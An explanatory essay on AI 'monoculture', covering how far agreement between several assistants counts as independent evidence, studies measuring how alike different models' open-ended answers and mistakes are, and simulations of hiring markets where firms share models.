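The woman who asked three assistants about compulsory voting should find three answers more convincing than one only to the extent that the sources are independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

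A standard formula gives that smaller number:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

In this formula, n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula is based on how far errors cancel when someone averages several estimates. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance (a measure of the typical size of the error) by n. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

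If the correlation r is 0, five sources count as five independent ones, and if r is 1, they count as one. At r = 0.6, they count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, and the woman's three assistants would count as about 1.4. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here. The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured real correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models judging texts counted as about 2.2 independent ones.

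An average correlation can hide structure, such as two tight clusters of models that are only weakly correlated with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore pairs the formula with a second measure, which splits the pattern of correlations into separate components and calculates each component's share of the total. The number of components, weighted by size, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For five sources with every correlation at 0.6, one component has 68% of the total and the other four have 8% each, which gives 2.05. This is higher than the formula's 1.5 because the second measure counts distinct patterns of error, including faint ones, while the formula measures how much information an average of the five would provide.

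The correlation in these formulas is between errors, not between answers. Two accurate sources will usually agree because both are right, which is no reason to distrust them. The formulas therefore suit a question such as how many percentage points compulsory voting adds to turnout, where an answer can be too high or too low. They do not apply to a contested question, such as whether a state should fine people who do not vote, because nobody can say how large each assistant's error is. For such questions it makes more sense to count the positions people hear.

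### Three assistants and four positions

Suppose people ask what the government should do about the cost of childcare, and that four positions cover the debate:

- **P1 (left):** free state nurseries
- **P2 (right):** a tax cut that parents can spend as they like
- **P3 (left):** longer paid parental leave
- **P4 (right):** looser staffing rules, so that private nurseries can charge less.

Suppose three assistants each have a third of the users. A tester examines them one at a time and passes any assistant that gives the left and the right equal space.

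The effective number of positions is one divided by the sum of the positions' squared shares. Political scientists count the parties in a parliament the same way, so that tiny parties count less than large ones. Four positions with a quarter of the space each give an effective number of 4. Two positions with 90% and 10% give only about 1.2, because people rarely hear the second.

Here are four possible markets to compare. In market A, all three assistants present P1 and P2 equally. In market B, the first presents P1 and P2, the second presents P3 and P4, and the third presents all four. In market C, all three assistants present all four positions. In market D, the first argues only for P1, the second only for P2, and the third only for P3.

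| Market | Breadth within an answer | Variety between models | Pooled range | Left-right test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | All pass |
| B | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4 | All pass |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | All pass |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | All fail |

The pooled range is the effective number of positions across all the answers. In market B, for example, P1 takes up half of the first assistant's answers, none of the second's and a quarter of the third's, an average of a quarter. The other three positions also average a quarter each, so the pooled range is 4. Breadth within an answer is the effective number of positions in a typical single answer, calculated as one divided by the average of the three assistants' sums of squares. Dividing the pooled range by the breadth gives the variety between models, which is 1 when the assistants are interchangeable.

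The left-right test cannot distinguish market A from market B, because all six assistants pass it. Yet people in market A never hear about parental leave or staffing rules, while people in market B hear all four positions equally often.

A stricter test of each assistant would not solve this. Suppose the tester also counts the positions in each answer, and the third assistant in market B now presents only P1 and P2. Every assistant in B then gets the same marks as its counterpart in A, for both balance and breadth. But the pooled range is still 3.6 in B, against 2 in A, because the second assistant in B presents the two positions that the others leave out. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio can show the difference if leaving out a position counts as a failure. Each assistant in A leaves out half of the positions, so if their omissions were independent, one position in eight would be missing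 from all three. Instead, half are missing from all three, which gives a ratio of 4, the highest possible at that failure rate.

The three assistants in Market C are as alike as those in Market A, but users in C miss nothing because each answer covers the whole debate. A researcher who measured only similarity would find a perfect monoculture in both markets. Similarity narrows the pooled range only when the answers have gaps in the same places.

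C also retains more variety than B when one company dominates. If 90% of people use the first assistant and 5% use each of the others, the pooled range in B falls from 4 to 2.3, while in C it stays at 4.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar case for a well-designed monoculture. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates under three arrangements: all the firms share one imperfect estimate of each candidate, each firm makes its own, or all the firms share the average of those separate estimates. The shared average did best, followed closely by the separate estimates, with the single shared estimate somewhat further behind. Pooling works because every decision then draws on all the firms' information. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone still has to produce the separate estimates before they can be combined.

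Assistants face a similar difficulty. Market C has no gaps only if the four positions in the example cover the whole debate. If there is a fifth, such as requiring large employers to run nurseries, three identical assistants will all omit it unless each is designed to include it. An assistant can also mention every position but give some of them very little space. If it gives 45% of its answer to P1, 45% to P2 and 5% to each of the others, it passes the left-right test, but its effective number is only 2.4.

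Every assistant in market D fails the test, yet D's pooled range is wider than that of A, where every assistant passes. D is still not a good market, because each person hears only one side and two of the three assistants argue for the left. But if regulators required all three assistants to be balanced, and the companies responded by adopting P1 and P2, D would become A and its pooled range would narrow. B, C and D each suggest a different remedy for the narrowness of A, with its own drawbacks.

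The counts depend on how one divides up the debate. Splitting free nurseries into national and local schemes would raise them, and merging all forms of public spending would lower them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* makes the related point that excess agreement varies with the models and questions a researcher includes. The effective number also does not measure the quality of positions, so four foolish ideas score as highly as four sensible ones.

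### Where conversation differs from hiring

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms receive the same ranking from their vendor, whereas competing assistants are at most similar. Partial similarity does less harm than complete similarity, and the effective-number formula gives a rough idea of how much less. Five sources count as 2.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, and as 1.5 at a correlation of 0.6. A theoretical result about identical algorithms therefore does not show how much variety a market of similar assistants loses.

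The loss in their model also depends on scarcity, since two firms cannot hire the same person. Arguments are not scarce, so the loss does not apply directly to conversation.

Conversation is not clearly safer than hiring, because scarcity also protects job applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that when the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of applicants who get one. Even if every firm prefers the same people, each of them can take only one job, so the firms have to accept applicants with lower scores. Arguments are not limited in this way. Three assistants can all present free nurseries and tax cuts to every user and never mention parental leave. Hedden and Raghavan compare such cases to film awards, where nothing prevents every jury from honouring the same actor.

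Hedden and Raghavan also regard a lack of exploration as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In one of their models, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options without knowing how often each succeeds, and everyone picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck early on can lead them all to abandon the better option and never find out that it was better. It is more likely that some people stick with the better option when they are split into groups that each see only their own record, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period the population as a whole then identifies it more often.

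Most firms cannot hire their first choice, so they have to explore to some extent. People asking an assistant about childcare do not, so this model fits conversations with assistants better than the hiring models do. But Hedden and Raghavan add that a little randomness, or a minority of people with unusual tastes, can be enough to keep some people trying the neglected option. If even a few users keep looking for unusual proposals, other users may eventually hear about those proposals.

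A user can also ask again, which an applicant usually cannot. Someone who has read about free nurseries and tax cuts can type "what else?" and may well be told about parental leave. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* finds that changing the prompt produces some diversity even within one model. This advantage mostly helps people who suspect that something is missing, though, and an answer that presents two sides fairly gives readers little reason to think there is a third.

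Millions of differently worded questions may not be enough to produce varied answers. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) studied how language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Rewording a prompt did little to change which answers a model ranked highly, but switching to a different model could change the ranking greatly. This suggests that consulting a second assistant is worthwhile, at least for tasks like this one.

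Raghavan is optimistic that markets will correct much of the problem. In his game-theoretic model, stronger competition leads people who use AI to produce more varied work, though still less varied than would be best for everyone. An advertising agency whose slogan matches its competitor's has a strong reason to try another model. But this pressure exists only where sameness harms the user. A parent who wants to understand childcare policy notices no loss when her neighbour receives the same answer, so she has no reason to pay for a different one.

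### Tasks that allow only one answer

Market C depends on answers that can include several positions, but many tasks allow only one. A parent may ask an assistant to draft a letter urging a politician to adopt one childcare reform, or an assistant acting for a user may have to choose one nursery. Breadth within each answer is then 1 by definition, so the pooled range has to come from differences between answers.

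Variety can come from differences between models, as in market D, or from a single model whose answers vary. Suppose all three assistants are identical, but each picks one of the four reforms at random every time a parent asks for a letter. The pooled range is 4, the same as in market C, even though every letter argues for one position. If the assistants always pick free nurseries, the pooled range is 1. Repetition within a model matters a great deal when each answer can hold only one position, but little when each answer is broad.

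Balance also becomes harder to test. A letter in favour of free nurseries will fail a left-right test that looks at one answer. A tester could instead ask the same assistant for 100 letters and check that half support left-wing reforms, but an assistant that chose at random between free nurseries and tax cuts would pass. If its competitors did the same, the public would be back in market A.

Models given a free choice do not seem to vary their answers much. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 language models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. That share limits the effective number of words to about 6, even if every other answer was different, although English has many thousands. The choice of word has no consequences here, but the same habit would matter if the models were choosing a nursery or a reform.

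Scarcity can also return. A nursery that no assistant ever recommends is much like an applicant whom every employer rejects, and Bommasani and colleagues' measure applies to it directly. A model that gives the best recommendation in isolation may also become less useful once everyone follows its advice, because the nursery will fill up. Raghavan found a similar effect in Scattergories, where the best model for a player depended on how many others were playing.

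Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that whether uniform output is a problem depends on the task. A pooled range of 1 is right if a parent asks how many days of leave the law allows. If she asks which reform to campaign for, it would mean every parent who asked was campaigning for the same reform.

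## How similar open-ended answers are across developers

The childcare example used an assumed amount of overlap between the three assistants. Researchers have measured the overlap between real models, mostly on open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. The studies that include people find that models' answers resemble each other more than people's answers do. Researchers disagree about how large the effect is and whether it is growing, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure similarity.

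### How embedding similarity works

Most of the studies use embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Its developers train it to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

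Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If one answer becomes (3, 4) and another becomes (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two vectors at right angles score 0, and two that point the same way score 1. Some researchers report distance instead, which is one minus the similarity. To compare two models, researchers collect answers from both to the same prompts, calculate the similarity of each pair of answers, and take the average.

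Similarity scores depend on the embedding model, so they have no fixed meaning. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that different people had written to the same prompt, and found an average similarity of 0.657 with one embedding model and 0.727 with another. A score of 0.8 between two assistants is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unremarkable answers would score on the same scale.

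### Answers to everyday requests

The best-known results are in *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 requests that allow many good answers from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. More than half involve creative writing, and others ask for explanations, ideas or thoughts about hypothetical situations. For the main tests, they gave 100 of these requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. Not all of the 100 were fully open-ended. When volunteers judged how many reasonable answers each request had, 19% of their judgments were "fewer than 3".

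Each model tended to give similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were somewhat less alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

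Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." That match is less relevant here because both models came from the same developer.

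Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about 8 different models. If no model's answers resembled another's, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that about 22 models would appear among the 50 if the models were interchangeable. The models' answers clearly overlap, but the models are not interchangeable.

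### How much comes from the question itself

A more serious objection from Schaeffer's team concerns the random pairs, which pair answers to different requests. A blurb for an invented religion and a description of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen share no subject, vocabulary or format. Compared with pairs like that, almost any two answers to the same request will look alike, whoever wrote them.

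A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers from 43 of the models in the original study and grouped them by idea, once with a clustering algorithm and once with a language model that read the texts. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 under the algorithm's grouping and 0.70 under the language model's. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of convergence.

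This makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of the original study's pairs of answers from the same model to the same request scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Averages between different models start at 0.71, which is about what answers with different ideas score. Some pairs of models may therefore share few ideas, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are about 0.1 above that level. Jiang and colleagues revised their text in October 2026 to describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

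Davey and colleagues provide the comparison the objection calls for, with people answering the same prompts as models. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a dataset written by volunteers, with about three human answers to each, and gave the same prompts to 23 models. With the embedding model that Jiang's team used, the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. So the shared prompt accounts for most of the similarity between different models' answers, and having models answer instead of people adds about 0.09.

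The difference between models and people held in every language except Basque, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than people were. All eight exceptions involved very small models whose answers in some languages broke down into gibberish. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison. Davey's team showed that length does not explain repetition within a model. They confirmed that repetition with three embedding models but used only one to measure similarity between models.

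The gap looks larger on creativity tests, where variety is the whole point. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three such tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of words, each suggested by the one before, and the Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. These are the average distances between two sets of answers, where a higher number means more variety:

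| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the three tests. The form of the answers partly explains why the models' answers were more alike than people's. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for each object, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size.

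They also compared five of Meta's Llama models with each other. The average distance was 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers, so in this test switching developers added almost no more variety than switching between Llama models. Their journal article, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), keeps the main conclusion that models' answers resemble each other far more than people's do.

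Another method is to count identical answers instead of comparing embeddings. Parikh has expanded the census of one-word answers to 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", asking each model up to eight times. "Serendipity" now makes up 46% of freely chosen words. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and 95% of the trees were oaks. When models did not give the most common answer, they still tended to agree on the alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's answers in published records. This is solid evidence of a shared habit, but two assistants that name the same tree might still raise different arguments when explaining compulsory voting.

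Metaphors about time are a little closer to real ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared more rarely, so the answers did not form two clusters. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The effective number of metaphors among these answers was 1.86, calculated with a formula that gives rare images more weight than the one used for the childcare positions.

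So the critics disproved the description and, for this one prompt, found something narrower. The pattern must also appear across companies. Google's four models gave 200 of the 750 answers. Even if every answer from the other companies' models had mentioned a river, at least 54 of Google's, or 27%, must have mentioned one too. The same calculation gives minimums of 42% for OpenAI and 51% for Anthropic. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows what share of people would make that comparison if asked today. The team tried to find out with a small online survey, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

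### Similar content in different words

An embedding also reduces a whole answer to one point, which hides much of what a reader would notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three raters per pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. A method that uses the same embedding model but looks for a counterpart to each sentence in the other answer had a correlation of 0.606.

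In one of their examples, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Two answers about compulsory voting, for instance, will have similar embeddings because they share a subject and much of its vocabulary, even if only one mentions the protest vote. That argument might take up only one sentence in twenty, but it matters more than the rest of the answer for which views reach the public.

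Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 everyday requests, using 25 measures that range from content to grammar, layout and stock phrases. To put these on a common scale, they calculated

normalised similarity = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

A score of 1 means that switching to another model gives no more variety than asking the same one again. A score of 0 means that different models' answers to one request differ as much as randomly paired answers. For embeddings, the calculation is (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905. Five of the measures show the range:

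| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

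Qiu's team conclude that models say similar things in different words. The way an assistant opens an answer is almost enough to identify it, while the content is much less distinctive.

The normalised scores rely on the same distant random pairs that Schaeffer's team criticised, so the raw distances are also worth checking. Under sentence matching, two answers differ by 0.263 when they come from the same model and by 0.321 when they come from different models, an increase of about a fifth. Sentence matching is the better measure of meaning, and it shows more variety than embeddings do, both between models and within each one. This gives little reason to think that asking a second assistant adds much beyond asking the first one again.

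Similarity also depends on the kind of text. In *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, Hao (2026) had four models, all from OpenAI, reply to 61 chat messages from people who were solving science problems in pairs. When the models saw only the message, replies from the same model had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, but replies from different models scored only 0.44 to 0.60. Hao used a different embedding model, so the levels are not strictly comparable with those above, but the drop is much steeper than in the other studies. Perhaps a single message from someone else's conversation can be interpreted in more ways than a request for a product description.

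### Changing the settings or the prompt

A model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The results in *Artificial Hivemind* come from a temperature of 1.0. Jiang and colleagues also tried 2.0 with "min-p" sampling, which keeps the text coherent by excluding words that are much less likely than the most likely one. This reduced the number of nearly identical answers, but 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7.

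They took this as a sign that sampling settings alone will not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a poor choice for the test, because a reanalysis of human ratings collected by its inventors found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. If min-p does not increase diversity, its failure here is not evidence about other methods.

Schaeffer's team tried rewording the prompt instead. The most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of how many directions the pooled answers spread out in rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, though the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. Rewording seems to make the most common idea less dominant without clearly adding new ones, and much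 of the apparent gain in variety is probably in the phrasing.

Wenger and Kenett got a similar result by changing the models' standing instructions for the Alternate Uses Task. Asking for bold, original answers and promising $200 for the top score raised the average distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

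### Scoring answers that divide people

Post-training often relies on automatic scores, so it matters whether those scores allow for differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or choosing between each pair of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which score answers during training) and four language models used as judges.

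All three kinds of score correlated less well with the human ratings when people either considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with each other. A reward model may therefore score one answer well above another that people like just as much, and a model trained on those scores would then drift towards the higher-scoring answer. Part of the weaker correlation is a statistical effect, however, because even a good score will correlate less well with average ratings that hardly differ. The finding shows that these scores are unreliable in such cases, but it does not show that they all favour the same answers.

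### Whether models are growing more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models from different providers became more alike over time, using 68 models from 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered ten Alternate Uses prompts and Jiang's 100 everyday requests, once each. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and measured the distance between models from different providers within each group.

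On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first group to below 0.40 in the last, a drop of more than a fifth. On everyday requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, or roughly 5%. To check that companies with many models were not driving the result, the researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per company in each group. Both trends were downward every time, so the direction is fairly secure for these models, though the change on everyday requests is small. The steeper fall comes from a test that treats each model's whole list of uses as one text, so the vectors would also move closer together if newer models had settled on a similar length and style of list.

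Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models, with one release per family in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Like Patel's team, they found that different models moved closer together on embedding distance, by 10%. But the distance between different models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, out of 25 in total. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. If this pattern holds generally, asking the same assistant twice is becoming less useful, while asking a different one is becoming more useful.

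The count of 14 out of 21 treats differences in sign-offs and differences in arguments as equally important, though. The largest increases were in how answers close (169%), how they open (85%) and how varied their vocabulary is (78%), none of which affects the range of views people encounter. On sentence matching, the measure that bears on content, the distance between models grew by 9.6%. Differences in answer length also grew, by 31.5%, and a long answer will contain sentences with no counterpart in a short one. Some of the new variety may therefore come from one model saying more than another, which could still be useful to readers if the extra sentences contain extra ideas.

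The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that answers' embeddings converge, but embeddings mainly capture an answer's subject and general approach. Only Qiu's team also measured the specific points in the answers, and these diverged. Assistants may be converging on the same broad answers while still differing in the details.

They also studied different models, and this limits what either can show about the assistants that most people use:

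| Study | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Hivemind* | 25 in detail, both open and closed | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Wenger and Kenett | 7 in the main comparison | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 |
| Patel and colleagues | 68, about half of them closed | releases up to July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 15 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
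| Davey and colleagues | 23, all open-weight | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 15 open-weight, plus 3 lightweight models | Gemma, Granite; GPT-5.4 Nano |
| Parikh | 105 | GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 |

All 15 models behind Qiu's trend are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their internal numbers. The three others, from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, appear only in the snapshot of current models. The finding that models are growing apart is therefore not based on any ChatGPT, Claude or main Gemini models, and Qiu's team warn that larger proprietary systems may behave differently.

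Parikh has the most recent evidence on the leading assistants, but it covers only one-word answers. The census measures, in bits, how surprising each model's answers are given the other models' answers. A score one bit lower means that the answers are, on average, twice as likely to match those of the other models. OpenAI's score fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional of the 105 models, but rose again to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh finds no clear trend across all the companies after adjusting for model size.

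The similarity between models' answers also changes during training. Qiu and colleagues compared two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the embedding distance between the two was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In this comparison, the finer measures of content, sentence matching and shared wording, also showed the models becoming more alike, but their headings, openings and closings became less alike. The Allen Institute for AI produced both models, so the comparison cannot show whether competitors that don't share data and methods converge at the same stage.

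## When agreement between models is more than chance or correctness

If ChatGPT and Claude both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, their agreement is explained by the fact that both are right. A high rate of agreement therefore proves little about a common influence until researchers estimate how often independent models would agree. That expected rate is the baseline, and many findings about monoculture depend on how researchers choose it.

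### How much agreement accuracy explains

Suppose one model answers a share p of questions correctly, another answers a share q correctly, and neither model's mistakes have anything to do with the other's. Both will be right on pq of the questions and both wrong on (1 − p)(1 − q), so

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For models that are 90% and 80% accurate, this gives 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. If they agreed on 80% of the questions, only the extra six percentage points would need explaining.

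This formula counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. A stricter method is to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time, but the models actually matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

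A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who consulted both probably gained little from the second model.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Larger and more accurate models also tended to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, or about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same increase in accuracy adds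 only about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so a common developer matters more than accuracy there.

Random picking understates how often independent answers would agree by chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of the people who get Australia's capital wrong say Sydney, 20% say Melbourne and 10% say Perth. Two of these people, answering independently, will give the same wrong answer 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). This could explain some of the 60% agreement on HELM, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But several models may also give the same wrong answer because they all learned from the same web pages, and an analyst worried about shared training data would not want to subtract that agreement.

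Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that keeps every question and takes account of how confident each model is. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the results. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement follows the formula above, with two changes. The average probability that a model gives to correct options replaces its accuracy, and the term for joint errors is divided by the number of wrong options. The measure, called CAPA, is then

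CAPA = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

If the models are again 90% and 80% accurate and each question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 ÷ 3, or about 0.727. If the observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is 0.073 ÷ 0.273, or about 0.27. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

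Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim's team also found. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions.

This matters for tests that use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge that would have made the same mistake is less likely to catch it. The developers' tests of political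 even-handedness also rely on model graders. If the same tendency holds there, a model could get a good mark partly because its answers cover the same points the grader's own would.

### What shared errors do to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also used their models to simulate the kind of hiring market Kleinberg and Raghavan had analysed in theory. Twenty models rated real CVs against real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. When all the firms advertise the same job and use the same model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would get no interview. When 20 firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

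The results changed when Kim's team let 30 firms and 60 applicants compete for each other, with each firm able to hire one applicant. As the theory predicted, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used a single model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. Firms were least likely to hire the best applicants, as rated by humans, when they all used one model. Firms hired best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though these models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

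*Monoculture or Multiplicity* reports a more reassuring result, that few people are left without recourse. It also found some support for the opposite concern, that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one a decision-maker happens to use, but neither pattern dominated. Its results on exclusion may differ from those of Kim's simulation partly because the selection rules differ. A firm that interviews only a quarter of applicants rejects most of them however similar the models are.

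### Hard questions or shared blind spots

A baseline built only from accuracy treats every question as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan first posted in February 2026, shows how much this assumption matters. It re-examines Goel's study and Kim's, which Garg also worked on.

Suppose two independent models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. They will agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. An analyst who knows only that each model is 70% accurate will expect 58% agreement, and so will find eight points of excess agreement even though the models share no influences.

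To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then predicts how likely a given model is to get a given question right. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. When the predictions accounted only for ability, the correlations were strong, as in the earlier studies. When they also accounted for difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

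Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. This does not rule out Jo's objection, which concerns the overall level of agreement rather than how agreement changes with capability. Mixing easy and hard questions can raise the overall level even if the models' mistakes are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones.

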